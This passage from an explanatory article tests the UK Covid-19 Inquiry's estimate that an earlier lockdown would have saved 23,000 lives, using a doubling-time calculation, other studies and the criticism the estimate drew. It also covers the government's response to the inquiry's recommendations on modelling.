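The wording also became more certain as the figure was repeated. The body of the inquiry's report used "estimated" and "could have", as Connah pointed out, but the executive summary used "established". The press release and the short summary both used "modelling shows". BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths", in a sentence that didn't mention a model.

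Anyone can check the size of the reduction by hand. If the government had introduced every measure seven days earlier, and people had responded in the same way, the epidemic would have followed the same course from a smaller starting point. While immunity is low, the share of deaths avoided is roughly

1 − 2^(−7/T)

where T is the doubling time in days before the measures.

| Doubling time | Who used it | Share of deaths avoided | Deaths avoided, out of 48,600 |
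|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Pellis and colleagues and Public Health England, March 2020 | 80% | 39,000 |
| 3.7 to 4.2 days | Ferguson, looking back in 2023 | 69% to 73% | 33,000 to 36,000 |
| 5 to 6 days | SAGE, 16 March 2020 | 55% to 62% | 27,000 to 30,000 |
| 7.4 days | Nobody; this is the value that gives 48% | 48% | 23,000 |

A 48% reduction in deaths corresponds to an epidemic that doubled about every 7.4 days, slower than any of the estimates for mid-March. Ferguson's later figure, in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, implies a reduction of more than two-thirds. Even the top of the paper's interval, a 67% reduction, corresponds to a doubling time of 4.3 days.

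One possible explanation is that the 48% describes an earlier lockdown alone. Growth had probably slowed in the week from 16 to 23 March, when the voluntary measures were in force. If a lockdown on 16 March had replaced that week, the saving would depend on the slower growth, and a doubling time of 7.4 days would be plausible. But Ferguson told the regulator that the scenario moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown. Care homes might account for part of the difference, since an outbreak already inside one can continue whatever the rules outside. The published figures are not enough to show which explanation is right, and it would have been useful for the inquiry to ask.

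Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues got a larger number in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England* (2022). They estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74% by 1 June and prevented about 34,000 deaths. Their estimate is close to what the hand calculation gives for a doubling time of 3.6 days.

The hand calculation suggests that 23,000 is more likely too low than too high, provided people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. But it is no more reliable than the fitted model, which used far more data.

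### The criticism of February 2026

In February 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who write the newsletter *Trust the Evidence*, objected to the Covid inquiry's claim that 23,000 lives could have been saved. "Scenario models are 'what ifs'," they wrote, adding that such models explore the consequences of hypothetical actions and do not predict anything (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They pointed out that the inquiry had criticised ministers for confusing forecasts with scenarios, and accused it of making a similar mistake by presenting a scenario as historical fact.

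That accusation is fair to the executive summary, and the regulator had already made much the same point, but it is less fair to the body of the report. Estimating what a different decision would have done requires a "what if" scenario about the past, so the use of a scenario is no reason to ignore the 23,000 figure.

Their other objections, as Johnston reports them, vary in strength. They say the estimate did not come from a peer-reviewed journal study, but it came from the work of Knock and colleagues, which is one. They also say it combines the effects of compulsory and voluntary measures, which is correct, at least on Ferguson's account of the scenario. Finally, they argue that nobody can test the assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading or how the public would have reacted. Hospital admissions and deaths do provide a partial test of the speed of spread, and faster growth would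 raise the estimate.

The scenario's main weakness is its assumption about how the public would have reacted. It moves the voluntary measures to 9 March, when Britain had recorded only a handful of COVID-19 deaths. People might have taken the advice less seriously then than they did a week later, after the news from Italy had got worse. If so, the benefit would have been smaller, and no data from March 2020 can show by how much.

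In Trust the Evidence's *The politics of timing and the fear of speaking out*, Heneghan and Jefferson also argue that infections peaked around mid-March, before the lockdown. They start from the peak in deaths on 8 April and subtract about three weeks, the typical delay from infection to death. Subtracting 21 days gives 18 March, and subtracting the 17-day delay in the Oxford study gives 22 March. The delay varies between patients, so neither date is exact, but both fall between the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown.

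If that is right, the voluntary measures and people's own caution did much to reduce transmission, contrary to Knock and colleagues' finding that only the national lockdown consistently brought the reproduction number below one. This would weaken the claim that a compulsory lockdown was essential, but not the case for acting sooner, because infections that stop growing a week earlier peak at a lower level. The inquiry found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

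The inquiry's spokesperson answered the February criticism by repeating the concession about "established" and saying that staff now check statistics in summaries more carefully. The inquiry did not withdraw the figure. Connah had already given the better defence, that Hallett based her conclusion about the date on all the evidence she heard and used the model to illustrate it. In any growing epidemic, taking the same measures a week earlier means fewer first-wave deaths, whatever the exact doubling time, so the direction of the finding is much more reliable than the number.

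An earlier lockdown also probably would not have just postponed the deaths. Surveys found that about 6% or 7% of people in England had caught the virus in the first wave. Halving that would have left roughly 3% more of the population susceptible in the autumn, too few to make the second wave much worse.

The government responded to the inquiry on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with the 19 recommendations. In the foreword, the Cabinet Office lists "a failure to respond quickly enough" among the then government's failures, but doesn't repeat the 23,000 figure. Several of the commitments affect how ministers will get and use modelling. Crisis guidance updated in April 2025 recommends two Cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations, which should make it clearer who is asking the scientists for advice. The Government Office for Science promised to refresh its register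 of experts during 2026 to draw on more disciplines and institutions. This could help with a complaint by Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller on SPI-M-O, that Imperial and LSHTM had dominated the group and made its advice less robust. The office will consider open calls for applications only as a longer-term ambition, because it expects them to take a lot of staff time. The public can follow progress on an online dashboard, linked from the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).
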